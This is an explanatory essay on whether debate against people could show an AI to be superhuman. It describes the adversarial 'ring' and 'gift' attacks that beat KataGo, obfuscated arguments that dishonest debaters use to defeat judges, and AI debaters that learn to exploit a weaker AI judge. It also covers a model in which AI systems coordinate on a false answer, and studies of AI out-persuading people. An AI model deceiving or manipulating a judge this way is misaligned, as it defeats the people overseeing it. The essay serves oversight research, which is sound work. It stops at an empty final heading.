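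Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, puts him at about sixth dan, roughly the level of an international master in chess, and says that its readers probably could not do what he did. Other players have since used the attack successfully against KataGo and four other top Go programs.

People had been using KataGo since 2019, many of them professionals who studied their own games with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. For about three years, anyone could have looked for a way to beat KataGo consistently, and the fact that nobody had found one would have looked like good evidence that none existed.

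### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of the program's training games from positions containing such rings. With this training, KataGo soon lost hardly any games to the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

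In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The other was to replace the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, in case the usual design caused the vulnerability. They then trained a new attacker against each system.

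| System under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after 1.4 years of it | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

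All of these attackers used some form of the ring. The forms look much the same to a person, and anyone who can defend against one can probably defend against them all. The programs learned to handle the particular rings in their training but kept losing to new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exposes its errors in judging which groups are safe.

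The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rules then prevent it from capturing back. The attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead. Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand, but in the game recorded in *Adversarial policies in Go* KataGo was playing at a single visit, which makes it much weaker. According to the page, the attack needs more precision at higher visits and is hard for people to learn.

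The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Most of the new attackers won less often than the first one had against the unprotected program, and some almost never won once KataGo searched far enough ahead. A later network design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), cut the ring attack's average success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the test used an existing attack. Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a known attack but harder to defend against a newly trained one.

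### Is KataGo superhuman?

The forum post about Pelrine's wins concludes from them that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. The debate test uses the same reasoning. Yet KataGo would still beat Pelrine, and everybody else, in ordinary games. Whether it is superhuman depends on whether the word describes its usual play or its play against someone who knows its worst weakness.

Tseng and colleagues define the stricter sense by calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do substantially better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over during the attack could save the ring almost every time. The rule of trusting the program over the expert does not hold in these positions.

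One participant in a forum discussion, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, suggests reporting both the rank of the best person a program can beat more than 40 per cent of the time and the rank of the weakest person who can beat it more than 60 per cent of the time. For most players, the two ranks would be close together. For KataGo, the first is that of the best player in the world and the second is that of an amateur at Pelrine's level or below. The gap between the two ranks is more informative than a rating or the word "superhuman".

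The debate test would record only a person's results against the AI system. If one person consistently beat the system in debate, they might be its intellectual superior, or they might have found something like the ring, an argument or a topic that the system mishandles every time. A person who fell for the same trick in ten debates would start to watch out for it, but KataGo does not change between games, so it will keep losing to the ring. We can tell the two explanations apart by checking how the winner does against other opponents. Pelrine's ordinary games show that he is a strong amateur, so his record against KataGo must reflect a weakness in KataGo.

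### What debate would need to be like a game

People were able to recognise superhuman chess and Go programs because the games have several features that debate may lack.

- The rules decide who won, whereas a debate needs a judge.
- Winning is all there is to success. A chess player cannot charm the opponent's king into checkmate, but a debater can win with a bad argument.
- The organisers can make the contest fair. Each player takes both colours in turn, and in Go the second player gets extra points. A debate topic may favour one side, and nobody knows by how much.
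- Games are cheap to repeat. Wang and colleagues could run 1,000 of them to measure a single win rate, whereas every debate takes up a judge's time.
- Programs can measure each other at levels beyond any person. Researchers who want AI systems to debate each other have appealed to the example of Go, but two Go programs do not need anyone to understand their game in order to find out who won.
- Results mostly carry over from one opponent to the next, so a single rating is useful. KataGo shows that this can fail even in Go, and a debater's success may depend much more on the topic and the audience.

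### Programs that can only play

Even if debate had all these features, a perfect record would show only that a system was good at debate. People once thought that skill at chess would show much more than that. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess.

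Deep Blue could not talk about anything. Scientific American explains that this should not have been surprising, because a machine does better at a well-defined task by leaving out whatever the task does not require. Le Roux and Mollard quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said before the match in Seoul that AlphaGo was more interesting than Deep Blue because its algorithms were potentially more general. He had a point, since AlphaZero later used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and the one that played Go could not play chess.

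Hofstadter's prediction was reasonable at the time. Every known good chess player was a person who could also do many other things, and it was hard to imagine playing that well without a mind like theirs. Someone who says today that only a generally capable system could out-argue everybody is making the same prediction about debate, and needs a better reason than that good human debaters can do other things too.

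## Who can tell which side won a debate?

A debate has no final score, so a judge has to decide who won. The judge could ask which side defended the right answer or which side argued better. These can differ, because a skilled debater may defeat a less skilled one who was right. The debate test depends on who argued better, but researchers have no independent way to check a verdict about that. Most of their experiments therefore measure whether the judge picked the right answer, which they can check.

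### Possible judges and their errors

A debate is simplest to judge when the loser concedes. Chess players resign once they see that they cannot save the game, and nobody disputes the result. But a debater may not notice that they have lost, or may notice and keep talking. In 2019, OpenAI ran debates between people about physics problems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that debaters defending a wrong answer often ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer.

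AI systems may have the opposite fault, sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others or give way under pressure even when the system was right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. A copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 26 per cent of the time, while one that was wrong but outnumbered switched to the right answer only 18 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models. The researchers had told each copy what to believe at the start, so these were not ordinary changes of mind. Still, a chatbot that concedes to a person may do so because it tends to give way, even if the person is wrong.

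Members of a lay audience have less at stake than the debaters, but they bring their own opinions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, or training judges. Paid audiences can also be careless. Barnes and colleagues first showed their debates to workers on an online job platform, who tried to finish as quickly as possible.

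Trained adjudicators pay closer attention and apply shared standards, but those standards may reward making many arguments over making good ones. Irving and colleagues point out that competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, so a debater can gain an advantage by making more points than the other side has time to address, even if some are bad. Barnes and colleagues switched to very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters, but the results were still unreliable.

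An AI judge is cheap enough to use thousands of times. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models and 507 from people. But an AI judge may have the same blind spots as an AI debater, and a debater that trains against it can learn which arguments it tends to accept. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained on mathematical problems with a weaker AI judge. The training made the debaters' proposed answers more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

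Comparing the debaters' answers with the ground truth avoids opinion altogether, but it does not show who argued better. If a coin toss gives the person the true side, she has the right answer before anyone speaks. Some topics also have no ground truth, such as whether cities should ban cars. Known answers are more useful for testing the other kinds of judge, since researchers can count how often a judge picks the true side.

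### How a novice can judge experts

Irving and colleagues make the strongest case that a judge can be much weaker than the debaters. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer. In their method, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

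"AI Safety via Debate" uses Go to explain how a weak judge could assess a stronger player's move. If AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player about as strong can tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with the best countermove it can find, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score. They have explored only one of an enormous number of possible games, but each had reason to play differently if it could find a better move, so the result is evidence of whether the first move was good.

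A debate in words could work the same way. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Even a traveller who hadn't thought about passports can weigh the last reply. The systems don't have to list everything relevant to the choice, because each has an incentive to raise the point that would most damage the other's case.

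Debate can let a judge test a claim that is too large to check directly. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot check every number, so the debater must also state how many primes are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

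Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge limited to quick checks can confirm proposed answers to problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably far larger. The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

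The proposal depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A liar has to keep inventing claims that fit the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't. In an informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the one pixel that each was allowed to reveal. A liar who called a cat's green eye a blade of grass would have to explain why there was no more green above or below it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play.

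They also ran an experiment without people. A program acting as the judge had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. Two other programs, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, then took turns choosing the pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent if the second program had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4 per cent if it could switch to another. Neither program could misreport the pixels, whereas debaters in an ordinary argument can misstate the evidence, and the judge may be unable to check it.

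The Go example also doesn't guarantee that two equal debaters will find each other's mistakes. KataGo still had trouble with rings of stones after years of playing against itself, and two copies of a debating system could likewise miss the same flaw. The judge would then take the lack of an objection as a sign that the argument was sound.

### When one debater is a weaker person

Irving and colleagues assume that the two debaters are about equally strong, because otherwise the stronger one may be able to lie in ways that the weaker one cannot refute. In their scheme, both debaters are AI systems, and using two copies of the same system makes them equal. In the debate test, one debater is a person, and people hold the test because nobody knows whether the system is stronger.

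A beginner who plays Go against AlphaZero will still reach the end of the game, when anybody can count the score, even if she never makes a good move. In a debate, however, somebody has to lead the argument to a claim that the judge can check. If the system's argument has a flaw and the person cannot find it, the debate never reaches such a claim. The judge hears an unanswered argument and cannot tell whether no answer exists or this opponent just didn't think of one.

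A successful lie matters less for the debate test than for the method Irving and colleagues proposed. A system that successfully defends a lie has argued better than the person, so a judge is right to declare it the winner, but can't infer from the win that its answer is true. If the person wins, she may be the better debater, or she may have had the true side of a question on which a lie is hard to defend.

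### Trying it with people

Barnes and colleagues used human debaters and judges to test whether lies are harder to defend than the truth. Two debaters understood a physics problem that confused the judge, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. One problem asked whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

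Debates in ordinary prose fell short of this because the dishonest debater kept moving the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each side made a few claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed objection became the whole subject of the next round. By the last round, the judge had to decide only a narrow point.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. When an opponent attacked a claim, they said they had meant something else. The researchers responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly. This procedure is designed for AI systems, which can be copied, and the researchers approximated it with people by using teams of two.

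### Flaws that nobody can find

The next problem was harder to fix. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which step contains the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding these factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who denies that they exist can claim that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could use that knowledge to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could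 explain why factoring is hard. They built less obvious arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they were studying.

In this method, the debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will probably be false, but neither the debater nor the opponent needs to know which ones.

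Checking a few steps at random won't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The judge could refuse to accept long arguments, but would then reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano also drew up honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. If a complete argument has 60 independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only about 55 per cent sure that they are all correct.

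Either side could use such an argument in the debate test. A system might defeat an expert who knows its argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. A person might also defeat a more capable system this way, much as Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo without being the better player.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason why better AI debaters might not solve the problem. An AI system may reach its answer through a short chain of reasoning that people cannot follow, and a version they could check step by step may be too long even for the AI to write out. The debaters then have to choose which parts to discuss without having seen the whole argument, so both can miss a mistake in it.

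In a newer method called prover-estimator debate, one AI system (the prover) breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another (the estimator) assigns each a probability. The estimator no longer has to identify which one is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

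The main assumption is stability. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work, this means roughly that an argument must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. The summary adds that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe: without it, dishonesty still gives debaters no advantage, but honest debaters may be unable to establish true answers. Stability could be difficult to achieve in long arguments. If the judge in the 60-step example became 98 per cent sure of each step instead of 99, confidence in the whole argument would drop from 55 to 30 per cent. The proof also concerns AI systems with similar computing power, so it does not apply to a person debating a much stronger opponent.

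### Conditions for the truth to win

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical model in which both debaters know everything relevant. The world consists of a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each. They do not lie, because the judge could check a disputed fact and punish the liar. The judge updates their belief correctly after each fact, but ignores why the debater chose to reveal it. The debate ends once each side has revealed N facts.

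When each debater can reveal up to N facts, the judge reaches the right answer if it depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the judge may end up as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which this can happen.

- On an unfair question, one side needs to show much more than the other. Suppose the honest debater says that all 50 bolts on a bridge are tight, and the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be tight or loose. If there is time to show only ten tight bolts, the judge will put the chance that the other 40 are tight at about one in a trillion. The dishonest debater can simply talk about something else.
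- In an unstable debate, any new fact can reverse the answer. If the question is whether the number of tight bolts is even, knowing 49 of them is no help at all. The judge may also side with whoever spoke last, round after round.
- Distracting evidence takes time to explain away. A dishonest debater raises one apparent problem after another, and the honest debater answers them until the judge's patience runs out.

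Debates work better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against the answer. Both sides then use their strongest evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the judge can sometimes stop early because the losing side has too little evidence left to catch up. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably not a good guide to the truth if changing who speaks last would greatly change the result. A judge can check for this without knowing the right answer.

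In a more recent model, the result depends on how many debaters there are. In Sornwanee (2026), *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, several AI systems know which of two answers is true. They choose their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds, and a person picks one of the answers. Each system mainly wants the person to pick its own answer and get the credit, which is equally likely to go to any system that gave the chosen answer. Each also cares slightly whether the person is right.

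Sornwanee proves that whether AI systems give a person the true answer can depend on whether the number of systems is even or odd. If evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing than evidence for the falsehood, but the systems would slightly prefer the person to be wrong, they all give the true answer when their number is even and the false one when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support but the systems would prefer the person to be right.

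This is because the side with more systems presents more evidence and wins. With two systems, a disagreement is a tie, and in the first case the slightly better evidence for the truth decides it. A system that argued alone for the false answer would lose, so both tell the truth. With three systems, there can be no tie. The two that speak last can always form a majority for the false answer, which they slightly prefer, and the first joins them to avoid losing. In all these cases the systems agree from the start, so no debate takes place.

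The proofs require exactly two possible answers, systems that reason perfectly about one another's choices, and enough rounds to overcome the person's initial opinion. They also assume that the systems can always find evidence for either answer, and that the person ignores the systems' role in selecting it. The differences in how convincing the evidence is, and in how much the systems care about the person, must be small. The model shows that adding one more debater can turn a unanimous true answer into a unanimous false one. It does not include a person debating a system that knows more, so it does not show that the debate test would reward the better debater.

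### Do judges reach the right answer?

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested human judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments. One statement in each pair was true. Most people know little about the topics, which included mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. In an arrangement called consultancy, other judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was not always the true one.

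| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72% | 48% |

The people who read a debate improved by more than chance would easily explain, but their accuracy started below one half, so giving up a false belief and guessing would also have improved it. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right at the end. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9 per cent of the time. The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain, because the two groups started from different levels of accuracy.

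Among judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all judges. This may be why weighting votes by confidence gave the best result. Discussion among the judges did not help, as 63 per cent were right before it and 62 per cent afterwards.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. This claim is about changes in accuracy. GPT-5.2 did improve by a statistically significant amount, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not statistically significant. All three of the larger models in the table were right more often than the people, both before and after the debate. They probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore be a better judge of these questions than a person, even though people learned more from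 the debate.

Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and earlier experiments fit this explanation. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes one that employed half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a whole story, but the judge could see only the genuine quotations they chose to show. According to Carro and colleagues, judges in this kind of experiment did better with a debate than with a single adviser. They also report that, when debaters and judges have the same information, other researchers have found that judges do not consistently do better with a debate than when they simply answer the question.

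These results limit how much a single judge could contribute to the debate test. Carro and colleagues' human judges picked the true statement after a debate about 58 per cent of the time. If a judge picked the better debater equally often, a person who argued better than the system in every debate would win only about 58 debates in 100, too few to count as winning consistently.

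## Can people still beat AI systems in debate?

Organisers of contests between people and AI systems have mostly measured who was more persuasive, rather than who argued better. They asked listeners for their opinions before and after, and the side that moved those opinions further won. By this measure, a champion debater beat IBM's Project Debater in 2019. By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than champions in written conversation, and the largest study found nobody who reliably did better than the models.

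### Project Debater

In June 2018, Project Debater argued against Noa Ovadia, an Israeli national champion. Synced (2019) reports that the audience thought Project Debater had taught them more about the topic than she had. According to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, the system won one debate that year and almost tied another.

About 800 people watched the better-known contest with Harish Natarajan in San Francisco in February 2019. IBM chose the topic, whether the government should subsidise preschool, and gave both sides 15 minutes to prepare. The system, which had no internet connection, argued for subsidies, and Natarajan argued against them. According to Thubron's *Human champion beats IBM's AI in debating challenge*, the audience was made up of journalists, software engineers, technology insiders and top debaters from local schools. They voted before and after the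 debate, and whoever changed more minds would win.

Natarajan won, because opposition to subsidies, the side he argued, rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both times, so the 17-point swing represents about 71 of them. VentureBeat (2019) called this part of the contest a draw because 17 per cent had changed their minds on each side, but this is probably the same swing counted twice, since a 17-point rise in opposition and a 17-point fall in support would both be net movement towards Natarajan.

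The scoring rule helped Natarajan. Only 13 per cent of the voters agreed with him at the start, so he had 87 per cent left to convince. If most of those people already supported subsidies, the system had far fewer people to convince. Almost 60 per cent of the audience said that the system had enriched their knowledge of the subject, while about 20 per cent said this of Natarajan. The system would have won if IBM had chosen beforehand to score the debate on that question.

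In November 2019 the system appeared at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society. It supplied arguments to two human teams debating whether AI will do more harm than good (Fortune, 2019), but did not debate a human opponent itself.

IBM's researchers published a broader comparison in Nature in 2021. According to Scientific American, 15 people rated speeches by the system and by three expert debaters on nearly 80 topics. The system's opening statements scored well, but on average the system did slightly worse than the experts. It had most trouble keeping up an exchange that could go in any direction. A program can assemble an opening statement from stored newspaper articles, but a rebuttal has to address what the opponent has just said.

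### GPT-4 against people recruited online

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a language model that could respond to almost anything. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person had one written debate of about ten minutes, with either GPT-4 or another participant, on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. Each debater wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

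Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far each person had moved towards the opponent's side. Nobody else judged the debates, so when GPT-4 was the opponent, the result depended only on the ratings of the person it was trying to persuade.

In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 did best with this information. The odds that a participant would agree more with it after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between two people. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 26.0 to 160.7 per cent.

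Salvi and colleagues also express this result as 64.4 per cent, which is how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debater when the two were not equally persuasive. Gizmodo called the AI "64.4% more persuasive". Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) came closer, saying that it was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time, but did not mention that the figure excludes ties.

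Odds of 1.812 to 1 in GPT-4's favour correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4 per cent, and the same conversion gives a confidence interval from 56 to 72 per cent. Roughly, this means that among pairs of similar people, one who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, the person who debated GPT-4 ended up agreeing more with their opponent in 64.4 per cent of the pairs that did not tie. Ties must be common on a five-point scale, so GPT-4 would come out ahead in a smaller share of all pairs.

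Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, with an interval from −16.2 to 77.3, so it may have been no more persuasive than a person. People who received the information did not do significantly better or worse than people who didn't.

The experiment does not establish that GPT-4 won because it knew whom it was talking to. The paper at first reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, not 0.04, so it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still beat the human baseline.

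Participants tended to finish the debate more convinced of the side they had argued, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. The exception was those who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them. Someone who tests a chatbot by arguing with it in private may likewise become more certain mainly because of their own arguments.

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. People who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Perhaps they found it easier to concede to a machine, or took good arguments as a sign that their opponent was one. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the result for GPT-4 with personal information hardly changed when the researchers took people's guesses into account.

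Salvi and colleagues did not recruit expert debaters, though they suggest doing so in future work. Each person also debated only once, so they could not have found anyone who beat GPT-4 consistently.

### Simulated rounds of policy debate

Competitive debaters would object that a ten-minute exchange leaves out most of what they do. In American policy debate, one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. The teams give eight speeches in total, cross-examine each other, and support their claims with long quotations from published sources. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a program that can produce a whole debate of this kind. It divides the work among many copies of a language model, which search more than three million pieces of evidence from real tournaments, draft the arguments and criticise one another's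 drafts.

In 20 simulated rounds, DeepDebater argued against opening cases that people had written. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the transcripts and gave it nine wins in the ten rounds where it attacked a human plan and eight in the ten where it defended its own, for a total of 17. Roush and colleagues then had two other models judge the same transcripts. Claude gave DeepDebater 80 per cent of the rounds and GPT-4.1 gave it 83 per cent, although no whole number of wins in 20 rounds comes to 83 per cent.

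Nobody was there to answer DeepDebater's objections, so these do not count as wins against human debaters. A good debater who had written one of the opening cases might have defended it successfully. The judges' agreement is also weaker support than it looks, because all three are language models and may give high scores to the same features of machine-written argument.

People did judge one of the tests, in which five coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, rated three of DeepDebater's arguments and three written by people without knowing which were which. On average, they gave DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the human ones 3.65. The ratings suggest that DeepDebater can prepare good material, but three arguments are a small sample, and preparation was already what Project Debater did best.

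Robots debated people in person in the earlier rounds of China's first robot debate competition, which attracted 14 teams in 2025. People's Daily Online's *China’s first robot debate showcases surprising language and logic skills* gives no results for those debates. In the final, two robots debated whether robots will rule over humans. Judges scored them on criteria including logic, expression and adaptability, and the robot that argued against the idea won.

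### Champions against frontier models

Expert debaters competed with leading AI models in a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data. They released the paper as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review, and later added a follow-up survey.

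The experts and the models tried separately to persuade members of the public, rather than debating each other, and the researchers compared the results. In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract changes in the ratings that were not due to persuasion.

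The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on information. The human persuaders came from four groups.

- The 132 ordinary people were a representative British sample from Prolific. They received £12 an hour, and the best tenth of them earned a £10 bonus.
- The 87 tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks and four elimination rounds.
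- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and held about five practice conversations each.
- The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received £140 an hour and a week's notice of the topics.

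Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes within their own groups, with £1,000 for the best performer and smaller sums for the next three. Tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

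| Human persuaders | How far they moved listeners | How much further the AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

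The AI models were ahead of every group, and none of the intervals in the last column comes near zero. They were also ahead on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was smaller among listeners who already agreed with the proposal, and somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue.

The elite debaters did only about one point better than the tournament winners, who were amateurs with a talent for the task. The experiment therefore probably measured little of the skill that wins debate championships. Competitive debaters learn to defeat a trained opponent in front of judges who know the conventions, but here they had to win over a stranger in a chat window who might not have been arguing at all. Other people can't easily judge who argued better, because the researchers have published only 24 of the transcripts. They withheld the rest partly for privacy and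 partly because transcripts with persuasion scores could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

### Donations and fading opinions

People can say they have changed their minds without acting on it, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what individual donations achieve.

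Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per listener (1.5 to 11.6) and Claude by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. However, the canvassers worked in writing, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better or worse in speech or face to face, where rapport may matter more. It is also easier to give away a pound just received as a bonus than to make a monthly payment.

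In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Listeners from the fourth experiment received another pound to keep or donate, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

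### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying programs that beat them, so the researchers let 43 of the elite debaters study the AI. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's opinion. At any point in an old transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions with this tool, they argued about the same policies again.

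The coached participants had clearly learned something about the AI's style, as their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (The 6.0 differs from the table's 4.6 because it uses only the AI conversations from this experiment, while the table combines three experiments.) Eight hours of coaching is little compared with the nearly nine years these people had spent, on average, in competitive debate, but chess players have had decades to learn from programs and still lose to them.

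### Slowing the AI down

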